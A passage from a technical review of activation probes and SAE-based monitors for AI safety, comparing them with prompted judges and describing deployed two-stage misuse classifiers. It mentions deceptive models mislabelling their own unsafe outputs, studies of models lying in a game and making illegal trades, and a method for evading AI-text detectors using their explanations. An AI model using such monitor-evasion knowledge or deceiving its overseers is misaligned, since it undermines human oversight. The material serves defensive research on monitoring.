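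Tillman and Mossing raise a safety concern about asking a model to check its own outputs. If training had taught the model to deceive, the monitoring question could trigger it to label unsafe outputs as safe. A probe that works without a question can't trigger this behaviour in the same way.

### Small models as judges of personal data and hallucination

Goodfire reports that Rakuten's detector, an SAE probe on Llama 3.1 8B, reached an F1 of 96%, while the same model prompted as a judge reached only 51%. Larger judges did about as well as the probe, but at 2025 prices GPT-5 Mini cost 10 times as much as the probe and Claude Opus 4.1 cost 500 times as much.

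Goodfire notes that probes on raw activations give the same saving as SAE probes, because both run on the same small model. The difference between 51% and 96% doesn't measure how much the model detects but can't report, because the probe learned from labelled examples of the task, while the judge had only instructions. The judge also had to write out its findings, which a small model may do badly even if it detects a name. The fine-tuned DeBERTa, which had the same kind of training as the probe, did as well as the probe on exact matches.

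Xiong and colleagues found a similar gap for hallucination. They prompted each model to reason step by step about whether an answer was faithful to its source, then compared its judgements with those of RAGLens, their SAE detector, which uses the same model's activations. On RAGTruth, Llama-2-7B's own judgements had an AUC of 0.48, slightly worse than guessing, while RAGLens had an AUC of 0.88.

Part of that score may come from shortcuts in RAGTruth, which a judge without training labels can't learn. AggreFact is a fairer comparison because RAGLens had no training examples from it in this test. RAGLens scored 0.80 there, and the model's own judgement scored 0.57. But Llama-2-7B is a weak judge by current standards. Even Qwen3-0.6B, which is newer and much smaller, gave competitive judgements on AggreFact and TofuEval.

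RAGLens also beat stronger alternatives on Llama-2-7B's RAGTruth answers. It had an AUC of 0.84, compared with 0.73 for RAGAS, which prompts a language model to check an answer against its source. Its balanced accuracy was 0.76, compared with 0.64 for a fine-tuned Llama-2-13B. This one result isn't enough to conclude that fine-tuning is a poor choice for detecting hallucination, since fine-tuned models did as well as probes or better in the Rakuten and OpenAI comparisons.

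### Why activations can hold more than the answer

A judge's yes-or-no answer is itself a kind of linear probe. Apart from a rescaling step, a model scores each possible next token by multiplying its final activation h by that token's column in the last matrix, so

score("Yes") − score("No") = (u_yes − u_no)·h

where u_yes and u_no are the two columns. The direction u_yes − u_no is fixed, because the model learned it while training to produce text. Anything the activation holds along other directions has no effect on this difference. A trained probe can choose its own direction, and can also use an earlier layer, where the model may represent something that it doesn't carry through to the answer.

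The written answer also doesn't show how close the decision was. A model may write "Yes" whether it favours that answer slightly or overwhelmingly, so Tillman and Mossing scored the judge by the difference between the two tokens instead.

A probe also has the advantage of learning the company's own definition of harassment from labels. A prompted judge uses the model's usual sense of the word unless its instructions explain the difference. A probe can therefore outperform a judge even when the activations contain no information that the model couldn't give in its answer.

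Tillman and Mossing's hallucination test is less clean than it may seem. Although an answer to a factual question is either right or wrong, they kept only the questions that GPT-4o answered correctly five times out of five or not at all, so the label depends entirely on the question. A probe could do well by learning which kinds of question GPT-4o gets wrong, such as questions about obscure dates, without detecting anything about the particular answer. Such a probe would still be useful as a detector, but its success wouldn't be evidence that the model represented its answer as false.

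In *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?*, Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2026) tried to separate how much monitors benefit from training from how much they benefit from the original activations. Their monitors predicted whether a model had changed its answer because of a hint from the user or an instruction hidden in a tool's output. Each monitor was a set of small trainable matrices added to the model. These matrices became active only after the conversation ended and could use everything the model had computed up to then.

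The researchers trained some monitors on the original computation. Others had to make the same prediction after the model had processed an altered version of the conversation:

| Method | AUC across four models |
|---|---|
| Ask the model, with no training | 0.64–0.80 |
| Monitor, paraphrased conversation | 0.87–0.91 |
| Monitor, same text pasted into one message | 0.95–0.97 |
| Monitor, same text with an added system prompt | 0.95–0.97 |
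| Monitor, original computation | 0.96–0.98 |

Training made by far the largest difference. Access to the original computation improved on the best altered version by at most 0.014. It helped more on examples where paraphrasing the input changed the model's behaviour, which suggests that the original activations hold information that a second reading can't recover. These monitors are more powerful than linear probes, so the figures may not apply exactly to linear probes. But Oldfield and colleagues' result helps explain why a probe on a sidecar model can work so well without access to the main model's activations.

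### The cost per token

With 4,096 numbers per activation and 32,768 latents, as in the Rakuten detector, the SAE's encoder needs

4,096 × 32,768 ≈ 134 million multiplications per token.

A full pass through an 8-billion-parameter model takes about one multiplication per parameter, or 8 billion per token. The SAE encoder adds less than 2% to that, though it takes about 33,000 times as many multiplications as a linear probe, which needs only 4,096 per token.

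Xiong and colleagues point out that a developer can cut this further by computing only the latents the finished detector uses. That takes about 4 million multiplications for 1,000 latents and about 66,000 for 16. This works with ReLU or JumpReLU but not with TopK, so it doesn't work for Rakuten's detector, which uses a variant of TopK.

These sums leave out the pass that produces the activations, which adds computation only with a sidecar model. Rakuten's detector uses a sidecar model, so it needs about 8.1 billion multiplications per token with the SAE and 8.0 billion without it. A judge of the same size has to process its instructions as well as the text, then generate an answer one token at a time.

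Running a probe on live traffic also takes more time and hardware than its arithmetic alone suggests. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) built a probe with about 350,000 parameters for Beam, a model made by their company, Reflection AI. Their system held back each token until the probe had scored it, so that it could stop a harmful answer. With 64 users at once, the probe reduced the model's output by 4.8% when it shared the model's processors, and the typical wait for the first token rose from 288 to 385 milliseconds. Giving the probe its own processor cut the loss of output to 0.6% but required five processors instead of four.

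### When harmful messages are rare

Suppose a service receives a million messages, of which 1,000 are harmful. A detector with 95% recall and a 1% false-positive rate finds 950 of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 1% of the other 999,000, which is 9,990. Fewer than one alarm in eleven is real. In general, if a share π of messages is harmful,

share of alarms that are real = π × recall / (π × recall + (1 − π) × false-positive rate)

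For half the alarms to be real at the same recall, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.1%.

Blocking every flagged message would annoy nearly 10,000 innocent users, and running a large judge on all one million messages would be expensive. A two-stage system screens every message with a probe, which takes little compute, and sends only the suspicious ones to a larger model. Because the probe no longer blocks messages itself, the developer can lower the probe's threshold. At 99% recall and a 5% false-positive rate, the probe would send the larger model 990 harmful messages and 49,950 harmless ones, about 5% of the traffic.

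If the larger model then has 95% recall and a 1% false-positive rate, the whole system flags about 941 harmful messages and 500 harmless ones. Compared with the larger model alone, it misses about ten more harmful messages but produces one-twentieth as many false alarms and uses about one-twentieth as much computation.

This calculation assumes that the two detectors make unrelated mistakes. In practice, the harmless messages that reach the second stage are those that most resemble harmful ones. If the larger model wrongly flagged 10% of them instead of 1%, it would raise about 5,000 false alarms. A good second stage therefore needs to make fewer mistakes than the probe and make them on different messages.

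### Anthropic's two-stage system

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes a system that protects Claude from attempts to extract information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The first stage is a linear probe that uses raw activations from all the model's layers rather than SAE features. It scores the conversation continuously while the model writes its answer.

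Training such a probe is awkward because each conversation has a single label, while the probe has to score every token. If two conversations begin with the same harmless words and only one turns harmful, ordinary training pushes the probe to treat the shared beginning as half harmful. Cunningham and colleagues avoided this by averaging scores over 16 tokens and weighting the loss at each token t by

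w(t) = exp(s(t)/τ) / Σ_u exp(s(u)/τ)

where s(t) is the averaged score and τ controls how strongly the weights favour high scores. Tokens with low scores hardly count, so the probe can score the harmless beginning as harmless without penalty. A confident false alarm counts heavily.

When the probe's score passes a threshold, a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5 scores the conversation. The final decision weights the probe's score at 0.55 and the classifier's at 0.45. Over a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe sent about 5.5% of the traffic to the classifier, and the system marked 0.05% of queries for refusal.

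The next table compares four designs. It gives cost relative to the oldest design and counts an attack as a serious flaw if it got detailed answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions.

| Design | Relative cost | Serious flaws found by testers | Queries refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for prompts and answers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole conversation | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
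| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Linear probe, then probe and classifier together | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The system with the probe used about 40 times less compute than the single classifier and 8 times less than the earlier two-stage design. The evidence that it is also more secure is weak, because testers would have found only one or two flaws in 198,000 attempts even at the earlier design's rate.

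Cunningham and colleagues also compared the probe with fine-tuned classifiers on about 7,000 conversations in which testers had tried to get past the safeguards. With all thresholds set to refuse 0.1% of ordinary chats, the probe stopped more attacks than a small fine-tuned model and almost as many as the one based on Haiku 4.5, but it flagged more harmless scientific requests. The probe and the Haiku classifier together did better than either alone, and better than two fine-tuned classifiers together. The probe's and the Haiku classifier's scores were less correlated than those of the two fine-tuned classifiers, so the probe seems to make different mistakes.

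### Google DeepMind's two-stage system

Kramár and colleagues designed their probes to catch requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. Their two-stage system accepts prompts with probe scores below a lower threshold and flags those with scores above a higher one. A prompted Gemini model decides only the cases in between. Anthropic's system, by contrast, never refuses a query on the probe's score alone.

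These probes also work from raw activations. The table compares one of them with prompted models and a simple linear probe. The overall error is a weighted average, with the most weight on false alarms on ordinary traffic. The other columns show the share of attacks missed.

| Detector | Overall error | Known jailbreaks missed | Newly written disguised attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as judge | 2.04% | 8.7% | 20.7% |
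| Gemini 2.5 Pro as judge | 2.21% | 10.6% | 33.9% |
| Attention probe with a ten-token window | 2.64% | 2.4% | 42.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as judge | 3.71% | 10.6% | 41.8% |
| Linear probe, averaged over tokens | 6.18% | 70.5% | 47.6% |

The attention probe performed nearly as well as the two best judges at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. It missed fewer known jailbreaks than Flash but twice as many of the newly written attacks, so each could correct some of the other's errors. When Flash decided about 8% of cases and the probe decided the rest, the error was lower than with either alone, although the margins of error were wide. Kramár and colleagues report that a two-stage system can beat Flash at about a fiftieth of the cost. Their findings informed the probes that Google now runs on Gemini.

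### Probes trained on a million labels

Judges may not always be the more accurate stage. Alfano and colleagues trained their probe on over a million labelled sections of AI agents' work sessions, which included user requests, the model's reasoning and its use of tools. The probe reduces each activation to 64 numbers and passes them through a small recurrent network, which updates a running summary of the session at every token. It has no SAE. They compared it with three prompted models, of which Kimi K3 found the most harmful sections:

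| Test | Probe | Kimi K3 as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful sections found | 93.1% | 72.7% |
| Harmless sections flagged | 10.8% | 7.2% |
| Sessions with harmful content found | 94.1% | 92.6% |
| Harmless coding sessions flagged | 0.56% | 0.03% |

For each test, the researchers set the thresholds to flag at most 5% of harmless sessions in validation data. The probe was much better at locating harm within a session, but only slightly better at deciding whether a session contained any. Part of its lead in locating harm came from flagging more sections overall, including harmless ones, though it also did better when the researchers compared the two across a range of low false-positive rates.

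The labels favour the probe too. They came from another language model, which worked through a series of policy questions for each section, while the judges in the test made one call per section. The same process produced both the probe's training labels and the test labels. The comparison therefore shows that a probe that takes little compute to run can approximate a slow, multi-step judge, but not that probes are more accurate than judges that work through the same questions.

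On single requests from a separate benchmark, the judges did better at low false-positive rates. With thresholds set to flag 1% of harmless sessions, the probe found 68% of the harmful requests and flagged 2.0% of the harmless ones, while Kimi K3 found 58% and flagged 0.13%. At those rates, the probe would raise about 20,000 false alarms in the earlier example of a million messages and Kimi K3 about 1,300, so a judge would still be useful as a second stage.

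Other companies have also deployed activation probes. According to OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6, two of its models run with activation classifiers that can stop an unsafe answer while the model is writing it. Alfano and colleagues list the designs of six other recent probes, including ones from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. All six apply a linear map or a small neural network to the activations, and none uses SAE latents.

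## Using SAE latents to find faults in training data and explain alarms

An SAE can help a developer even if the finished detector doesn't contain one. People can interpret latents one at a time, so a developer can use them to see which patterns in the training data a classifier is likely to learn. If some of those patterns are unrelated to the target, the developer can correct the data and then train any kind of probe on it. Developers can also use latents to explain individual alarms, if they have correctly understood what each latent tracks.

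### The procedure

A developer who wants to inspect a dataset this way can follow these steps:

1. Train an SAE probe on the labelled texts and rank its latents by the size of their weights, or skip the training and rank all latents by the difference in class means.
2. For each of the top latents, read the texts on which it is most active, in both classes.
3. Decide whether the pattern belongs to the concept. Dangerous pathogens belong to a bioweapons request, but question marks don't.
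4. Fix the data, either by removing the pattern from both classes or by adding examples that break its link with the label.
5. Retrain and look again, because a strong pattern can hide a weaker one.

Fixing the data works better than deleting the suspicious latent from the probe. Other latents may encode part of the same pattern, and a probe on raw activations has no latent to delete.

Smith and colleagues point out that the fault is in the training texts, so a developer could inspect them with public SAEs for a small model before training a probe on a larger one.

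### Faults that latents exposed

Bricken and colleagues often found a latent with a large negative weight among the most important ones in their bioweapons classifier, meaning that its activity pushed the classifier towards a harmless label. The latent responded to instructions about academic formatting, such as a word count or italic headings. It was active in 10–15% of the prompts in three synthetic datasets, and most of its activity there was on harmless prompts. Formatting instructions did correlate with harmlessness in that data, but they are weak evidence of whether the content is dangerous. The same kind of correlation also weakened the classifier trained on raw activations.

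The researchers then removed the latent and retrained the classifier. Performance fell on most of the synthetic test sets but stayed about the same on the human-written prompts. Several synthetic sets evidently shared the fault, so relying on it raised the classifier's scores on those sets, and a developer who looked only at those scores would have kept the latent.

Smith and colleagues found a simpler fault in an early version of their harmful-intent data. One of the latents that best separated the two classes seemed to track question marks. The harmless prompts, from the Alpaca dataset, included questions, while the harmful ones were all instructions. Latents also revealed some of the formatting differences that the team later removed, such as whether prompts ended in brackets.

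Kantamneni and colleagues found a similar problem in a dataset of texts by people and by ChatGPT. A single latent separated the two groups with an AUC of 0.82, but it was active mainly on full stops and other punctuation. The ChatGPT texts were more likely to end in a full stop, and the human texts in a space. This difference was unusually easy to exploit because the probes read only the last token of each text.

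The researchers also used a latent to find wrong labels in CoLA, a well-known dataset of sentences marked as grammatical or ungrammatical. The latent seemed to track ungrammatical text, but it was strongly active on some sentences labeled grammatical, such as "He will can go". The researchers then had three language models judge 1,000 CoLA sentences and took the majority vote. By that standard, 25% of the labels were wrong.

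That figure is probably too high. When native speakers checked CoLA labels, they disagreed with 13% of them. One of the supposed errors is "Gilgamesh wanted to seduce Ishtar, and seduce Ishtar he did", which is old-fashioned but correct English. Both the latent and the language models seem to have misclassified unusual sentences as ungrammatical.

On the sentences where the vote contradicted CoLA, the latent agreed with the vote more often than a probe with 128 latents did, and that probe agreed considerably more often than logistic regression on raw activations. This makes sense, because the SAE learned the latent without CoLA's labels and so could not copy their errors. The latent was useful for finding suspicious labels, but it wasn't a better grammar detector. All three methods had about the same accuracy on the full set of sentences, so the latent must have done worse where the labels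 were right.

### Finding the same faults without an SAE

Kantamneni and colleagues then checked whether they had needed the SAE. They ran the logistic regression trained on the ChatGPT data over more than 2.5 million tokens of ordinary text, and most of the tokens with the highest average scores were punctuation. For CoLA, they read the sentences labelled grammatical that logistic regression was most confident were ungrammatical. Most of these sentences, which included "Susan hopes herself to sleep", really were ungrammatical. A plain linear probe therefore also revealed both faults.

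However, the researchers had already found the faults with latents, and a pattern in a list is easier to recognise when one knows what to look for. A fairer test would give two groups the same flawed datasets, one with latents and the other with a linear probe, and compare how many faults each group finds in an hour. Character counts would be a good third method, since they would reveal question marks, closing brackets and final full stops. Academic formatting would be harder to find this way because people can ask for it in many ways.

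SAEs have two practical advantages. First, they separate patterns. A linear probe gives each text a single score, and if it relies on punctuation, length and topic at once, its highest-scoring texts will tend to have all three. A reader may notice the punctuation and miss the rest. An SAE probe lists latents separately, so weaker patterns get their own entries. Second, websites such as Neuronpedia already hold descriptions and example texts for the latents of many public SAEs, so developers using those SAEs don't have to collect them.

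Smith and colleagues' use of their SAE also affects how to interpret their main result. Their linear probe was nearly perfect on unfamiliar prompts, but they had first used SAE latents to clean its training data. Without the cleaning, the probe would presumably have learned the question marks and brackets too, and transferred less well. The team thinks it could have found the faults by simpler means given more time, but isn't sure it would have noticed the question marks if it had trained only linear probes.

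An SAE has a clearer advantage when there is no label. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes a search through 10,000 examples of the data used to fine-tune Tulu 3, an open chat model, for latents in the prompts that tended to occur with particular latents in the responses. Prompt latents for mathematics and for LaTeX, a typesetting language, occurred with a response latent for hope, because many answers to mathematics problems included the phrase "I hope it is correct". Researchers could not have trained a linear probe to find this pattern because they had not thought of it. Peng and colleagues recommend SAEs for this kind of discovery, and suggest using them to look for spurious correlations in existing medical prediction models.

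### Descriptions that mislead

No person has studied most latents, so a language model writes their descriptions. In the usual method, the model reads texts on which the latent is strongly, weakly and not at all active, and writes a short description. To test the description, a model uses it to predict how active the latent will be on other texts. The score is the rank correlation between the predicted and real values, so 1 means a perfect ordering and 0 means the description is no help.

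Some descriptions of latents are wrong. Kantamneni and colleagues found a latent that identified places in Italy with an AUC of 0.99, but its description was "names of researchers and scientific authors". The punctuation latent had a description about statistical data and measurements, and the latent that seemed to track text length had one about mathematical and programming notation. A developer who relied on the descriptions would have misunderstood all three latents, so the procedure above includes reading the texts themselves.

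A high average score for an SAE's descriptions can hide this problem. Smith and colleagues note that an average over all latents counts a rare latent as much as one that is always active. Suppose an SAE has 90 well-described latents, each active on 1% of texts, and 10 badly described latents, each active on 50%. Nine-tenths of the descriptions are good, but a typical text activates about five badly described latents and only about one well-described latent. Someone trying to explain an alarm would therefore see mostly bad descriptions. Smith and colleagues recommend also calculating an average that weights each latent by how often it is active.

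A latent may be inactive in the cases that matter even if its description fits the texts on which it is active. In *The Secret Agenda*, DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025) tested this with a game in which lying is the easiest way to win. Each model played the secret leader of one party, and the other players demanded to know which side it was on. All 38 models lied at least once.

The researchers then looked at a Gemma 2 model's latents during such lies. Latents with descriptions such as "deception and betrayal" and "deception and manipulation" were usually inactive, and only one, described as tracking secrecy, was reliably active. In Llama 3.3 70B, they also turned more than 100 latents up or down, including many with descriptions about lying. Turning down any single deception latent did not stop the lies. Turning down three at once occasionally did, but it also made the text barely coherent.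 By contrast, turning down latents about bananas kept the model from mentioning bananas, as expected.

These latents may track text about deception rather than deception itself, as Templeton and colleagues warned. Wu and colleagues also got poor results from latents chosen by their descriptions. DeLeeuw and colleagues call their findings preliminary. They ran few trials per model, and the prompt told the models to play ruthlessly to win, so deception in the game may not resemble deception that arises without such an instruction.

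In a second experiment, the researchers ignored the descriptions and looked for latents whose average activity differed between cases where a model made an illegal insider trade and cases where it refused. The two groups separated fairly clearly in plots of these latents. But the latents that differed most tracked features such as quantity fields in structured data and code for executing trades, so they may only reflect what a trade order looks like. The experiment used 149 prompts, and the researchers did not report accuracy on new ones.

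### Testing a description with new texts

A developer can test a latent's description by trying to disprove it. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* for latents that seemed to track reasoning. For each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, they took the 100 latents whose activity differed most between step-by-step solutions and ordinary text.

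First, they found the few words on which each latent was most active, inserted them into ordinary text and measured the effect:

d = (mean activation with the words − mean activation without them) / pooled standard deviation

If inserting three words raises a latent's average activation from 0.5 to 2.1, and the standard deviation is 1.6, the effect size d is 1.0. Ma and colleagues count a d of 0.8 or more as large. Depending on the combination, between 45% and 90% of the candidates became active after such insertions. Many of them apparently tracked words that are common in written reasoning, such as "wait", rather than the reasoning itself.

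A language model then tested the remaining latents adversarially. It wrote texts that contained no reasoning but activated the latent, and it reworded real solutions so that the latent became inactive although the meaning stayed the same. None of the latents examined passed all the tests.

The insertion test needs careful interpretation when the target is harmful intent. A latent for dangerous pathogens should activate if someone inserts "anthrax" into a recipe, so a large effect would not prove its description wrong. It would show that the latent responds to the subject, and that a probe relying on it will flag a history student who asks about anthrax. The same effect would be stronger evidence against the description "requests for help with causing harm", because inserting the word does not turn the recipe into such a request.

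Descriptions can also help a developer choose which latents a probe may use. Marks suggested a test of this kind in response to the negative results on harmful intent. Kantamneni and colleagues had already tried something close to this, using OpenAI's o1 model instead of a human judge. They took three eight-latent probes that transferred badly and had o1 rank each probe's latents by how relevant their descriptions were to the task. Keeping only the most relevant latents raised the AUC on unfamiliar data by 0.024 for one probe and 0.052 for another, but did not help the third.

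The gains were small compared with the losses they were meant to repair. In recognising the phrase "living room", the most relevant latent had an AUC of nearly 1.0 in English but only 0.64 in French. The latent that o1 ranked last, whose description was about laboratory equipment, did slightly better in French than any of the others. Either its description was wrong or the French test was faulty. Either way, choosing latents by description would have removed the one that did best in French.

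### Limiting chance discoveries

A search through thousands of latents will find some that match the labels by chance. Reading example texts doesn't fully protect against this, since people can easily see a pattern in ten examples even when there isn't one. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) borrows a statistical method that limits the share of matches that are due to chance.

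The method creates a fake copy of each latent, called a knockoff. The copies have the same averages as the real latents and nearly the same correlations with the other latents, but the method generates them without using the labels. Any link between a copy and the label beyond what the real latents already explain is therefore luck. The developer trains one logistic regression with an L1 penalty on the real latents and the copies together, then calculates for each latent k

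W(k) = |weight of latent k| − |weight of its copy|

A useful latent should get a much larger weight than its copy, so its W should be well above zero. For a useless latent, the real version and the copy are equally likely to get the larger weight, so W is as likely to be negative as positive. The number of latents with strongly negative W therefore gives an estimate of how many useless ones have a strongly positive W by luck. The developer picks the smallest threshold t for which

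(1 + number of latents with W ≤ −t) / (number of latents with W ≥ t) ≤ q

and keeps the latents with W of at least t. If 50 latents have a W of 0.2 or more and 4 have a W of −0.2 or less, the ratio is 5/50, or 0.1. A developer who accepts 10% false discoveries on average (q = 0.1) could then use 0.2 as the threshold.

Enkhbayar tried this with an SAE for the small model Pythia-70M, using 4,096 sentences from film reviews labeled for positive or negative sentiment. The method needs more texts than latents, so Enkhbayar tested only the 512 most active of the SAE's 32,768 latents. With q set to 0.1, the method kept 129 of them.

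The paper concludes that about a quarter of the latents carry information about sentiment. Its results don't show that the rest are noise, as it also concludes, because the test measures whether a latent adds anything to the others and can reject one that tracks sentiment well but duplicates another. Choosing the most active latents may also have left out informative ones that are rarely active. The 10% limit is only approximate because the copies come from a bell-shaped distribution, while real latents are zero on most texts.

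Knockoffs also can't detect spurious correlations. Academic formatting in the bioweapons data predicted harmlessness in several datasets, not just by chance in a small sample, so a knockoff test would probably have kept that latent. A developer can use the method to choose which latents to read, but someone still has to decide whether each pattern belongs to the concept.

### Detectors built to be audited

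Explanations matter most when an alarm has consequences for a person, such as a student whose essay a detector flags as written by AI. An explanation can list how much each latent added to the score, as in the invented bioweapons example earlier. In *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders*, Dugan, McDougall and colleagues (2026) built detectors that explain every decision this way and tested whether the explanations were correct.

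The detector is a logistic regression with an L1 penalty, trained on max-pooled latents from SAEs for four layers of Gemma-2-2B. A language model wrote a description of each latent, and a model then used the description to predict how active the latent would be on 50 documents. The regression was trained only on latents whose descriptions scored above 0.7. To explain a decision, the detector lists the latents that contributed most, with their descriptions.

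The table compares the AUCs of their detectors with those of a fine-tuned Gemma model and of a classifier based on more than 930 measures of style, such as punctuation and parts of speech. In the version shown, the researchers had first adapted the SAEs to text from the training set:

| Detector | Familiar text | Unfamiliar text, COLING | Unfamiliar text, RAID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned Gemma | 0.998 | 0.856 | 0.936 |
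| All latents | 0.978 | 0.959 | 0.953 |
| Only latents with good descriptions | 0.969 | 0.953 | 0.945 |
| Measures of style | 0.819 | 0.777 | 0.775 |

Dropping the badly described latents barely reduced the detectors' performance. The detectors also transferred better than the fine-tuned model, but this may not be due to the SAE. Fine-tuning changed the model to fit the training data, while the detectors used the original model's activations, and Dugan and colleagues didn't compare them with a linear probe on the same activations. When they trained SAEs on the fine-tuned model instead, the advantage on COLING disappeared.

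The explanations were tested by having a language model rewrite documents to remove one described pattern at a time. If the explanations are right, removing a pattern should change the detector's score by about the pattern's estimated contribution. On academic peer reviews, the rank correlation between estimated contributions and actual score changes was 0.69–0.81. On general text it was only 0.36–0.62, and for one detector the score moved in the expected direction for just 60% of latents, compared with 50% by chance. Restricting a detector to well-described latents raised the correlation in every case.

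Descriptions that score well on this test can still be wrong, because they tend to be too broad. Dugan and colleagues give the example of a latent that is active on "Tom" only after "Hello". If "Tom" always follows "Hello" in the data, the description will probably just mention "Tom", and the check on other documents won't reveal the mistake. In an informal test, about half of the latents they examined had near-perfect descriptions, and the rest had descriptions that were too broad to varying degrees.

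Every detector they trained on the peer reviews was almost perfect, even the one based on measures of style, which suggested that the task was too easy. The latents showed why. One was active on double colons after bold headings, which appeared in 54,293 reviews written by AI and 11 written by people. Another was active on a closing bracket followed by a full stop or similar mark, which appeared in 45,779 human reviews and 30 AI ones. That punctuation is so ordinary that the difference may come partly from how the files were processed.

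Whether such patterns are faults depends on what the detector is for. Kantamneni and colleagues treated the final full stop as spurious. Dugan and colleagues argue that if AI models consistently use a format, a detector has good reason to rely on it, and that its operators should decide case by case. But the double colons could disappear with the next model, and a person who formats reviews that way would have trouble proving they wrote them without AI. The word "thorough" is more worrying because 9,606 of the human reviews contained it, and it raised one detector's logit by 0.99 on average, which multiplies the odds of an AI verdict by about 2.7.

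Readable explanations also help people evade detection. When Dugan and colleagues asked a language model to make AI-written documents sound more human, at most 8.7% passed as human. When they gave the model the detector's list of active latents and had it revise each document three times, 60–100% passed. A company that shows explanations to its own reviewers may therefore not want to show them to everyone whose text it flags.

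## Why SAE latents lose or distort the signal

An SAE probe can fail even when its training data is clean and its latents have accurate descriptions. The SAE's encoder sets weak values to zero, the developer then keeps only some of the latents, and those latents may respond to fewer cases than they seem to. Each problem produces different symptoms, so a developer can often work out which one is affecting a particular detector.

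### Information missing from the reconstruction

Smith and colleagues tested for lost information by passing activations through their SAE and training a linear probe on the reconstructions. This probe could use all the active latents, not just a handful. On new prompts from the training sources, its AUC was only about 0.002 lower than that of a probe trained on the original activations. On out-of-distribution prompts, it was 0.048 lower with the original SAE and 0.039 lower after the team fine-tuned the SAE on chat data. The probe on original activations misranked about one in a thousand pairs of positive and negative out-of-distribution prompts, so the probes on reconstructions must have misranked 40 to 50 in a thousand.

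Several patterns may predict the label in training, which would explain why a probe on SAE latents loses accuracy only on unfamiliar data. Suppose five patterns each identify the harmful training prompts, and the SAE drops two of them. A probe can still classify familiar prompts perfectly with the other three. But if only the two missing patterns carry over to new jailbreaks, the probe fails on those jailbreaks.

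The same scores could also arise if the SAE kept all five patterns but weakened some, making the probe rely more on the wrong ones. To check, a developer can add some of the unfamiliar prompts to the training data and test on the rest. If the probe on rebuilt activations then scores as well as the probe on raw activations, the SAE kept the information.

Bricken and colleagues trained a classifier on only the reconstruction error, the part of the activation that the SAE leaves out. It did about as well as classifiers trained on the latents or on raw activations. They didn't investigate why, but suggested that shrinkage of the latents might be the cause. If a latent that should be 4 comes out as 3.5, 0.5 times its direction stays in the error, where a classifier can detect it.

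If that is right, a good classifier on the error doesn't prove that the SAE missed the concept. There is stronger evidence in the cases where classifiers on the latents did worse than classifiers on raw activations, because adding the error back closed the gap. If the error had only repeated information already in the latents, adding it would have helped little. Shrinkage is also unlikely to explain Smith and colleagues' result, because they used JumpReLU SAEs, which largely avoid it.

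### Why training drops weak or rare signals

An SAE is trained to make the squared reconstruction error small, whatever anyone later wants to detect. Deshpande (2026), in *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders*, worked out how much this matters in a simplified case, where the reconstruction can keep only a fixed number of directions. If the activations in a dataset have a total squared size of σ² along some direction, leaving that direction out has two different costs:

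cost in reconstruction error = σ²

cost to linear probes = (σ² / (σ² + c))²

The constant c reflects how strongly the probes penalise large weights. With c = 1, losing a direction with σ² = 100 adds 100 to the reconstruction error and reduces what probes can predict by 0.98. For a direction with σ² = 1, the corresponding figures are 1 and 0.25. The weaker direction therefore counts a hundred times less in the reconstruction loss, but only about four times less for an average probe. If a probe's label depends on the weaker direction, that direction may be the only one that matters for that probe.

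Deshpande also proved that two reconstructions can have the same error and sparsity but preserve different signals, so a low error doesn't guarantee that an SAE has kept the signal a detector needs. This also happened in three pairs of SAEs for GPT-2 small. One SAE in each pair had an extra training term to preserve what linear probes can predict, and it distorted those predictions 10.6–11.4% less than its partner, with practically the same reconstruction error.

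The function σ that makes latents sparse can remove a signal altogether. Suppose harmful intent appears as 40 weak signals, each adding 0.2 to the activation along its own direction. A linear probe that gives every direction a weight of 1 gets a total of 40 × 0.2 = 8, a very high score. If an SAE has one latent for each direction, with a threshold of 0.5, all 40 values fall below the threshold and all 40 latents are zero. The SAE probe then gets no signal, whatever its weights. Real values vary from token to token, so a few would exceed the threshold and some of the signal would survive.

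Rahman gave a similar explanation for the poor results of SAE probes on jailbreaks, and two earlier findings are consistent with it. With one small model, Xiong and colleagues got better detectors by using the values before σ. Kantamneni and colleagues got better probes from SAEs with more active latents.

SAEs may also miss rare signals, because a latent that is seldom active does little to reduce the average error. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built artificial activations from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time and some far more common than others. They trained four kinds of SAE, each with 3,200 latents. All four explained about 71% of the variance, normally a fairly good reconstruction, but the TopK SAE found only 43% of the features and the other three found 7–9%, nearly all of them among the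 most common. Nobody knows whether real activations are this crowded, so the percentages may not apply to language models. The bias towards common features probably does apply, so an SAE trained on ordinary web text could miss features for rare content such as instructions for growing a pathogen.

*Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) tested general-purpose SAEs for Gemma-2-9B on clinical text and found that a linear function of the model's activations could predict part of the reconstruction error. This suggests that the SAEs could have represented that part with more suitable latents. SAEs trained on clinical text left smaller errors that were less linearly predictable.

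To find out where a detector loses its signal, a developer can train the same kind of classifier on four inputs and compare the results on unfamiliar data:

1. the raw activation
2. all the SAE's values before σ
3. all the latents after σ
4. the k latents that the detector uses

An SAE normally has more latents than the activation has dimensions, so its values before σ still contain all the information in the activation. Any drop in performance between the first and second inputs therefore comes from training the classifier. A drop between the second and third suggests that σ removed useful information, and a drop between the third and fourth means that the chosen latents are too few or too narrow. With few labelled texts, a classifier trained on tens of thousands of latents may overfit, so the rebuilt activation is a better third input.

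### Latents that cover only part of a concept

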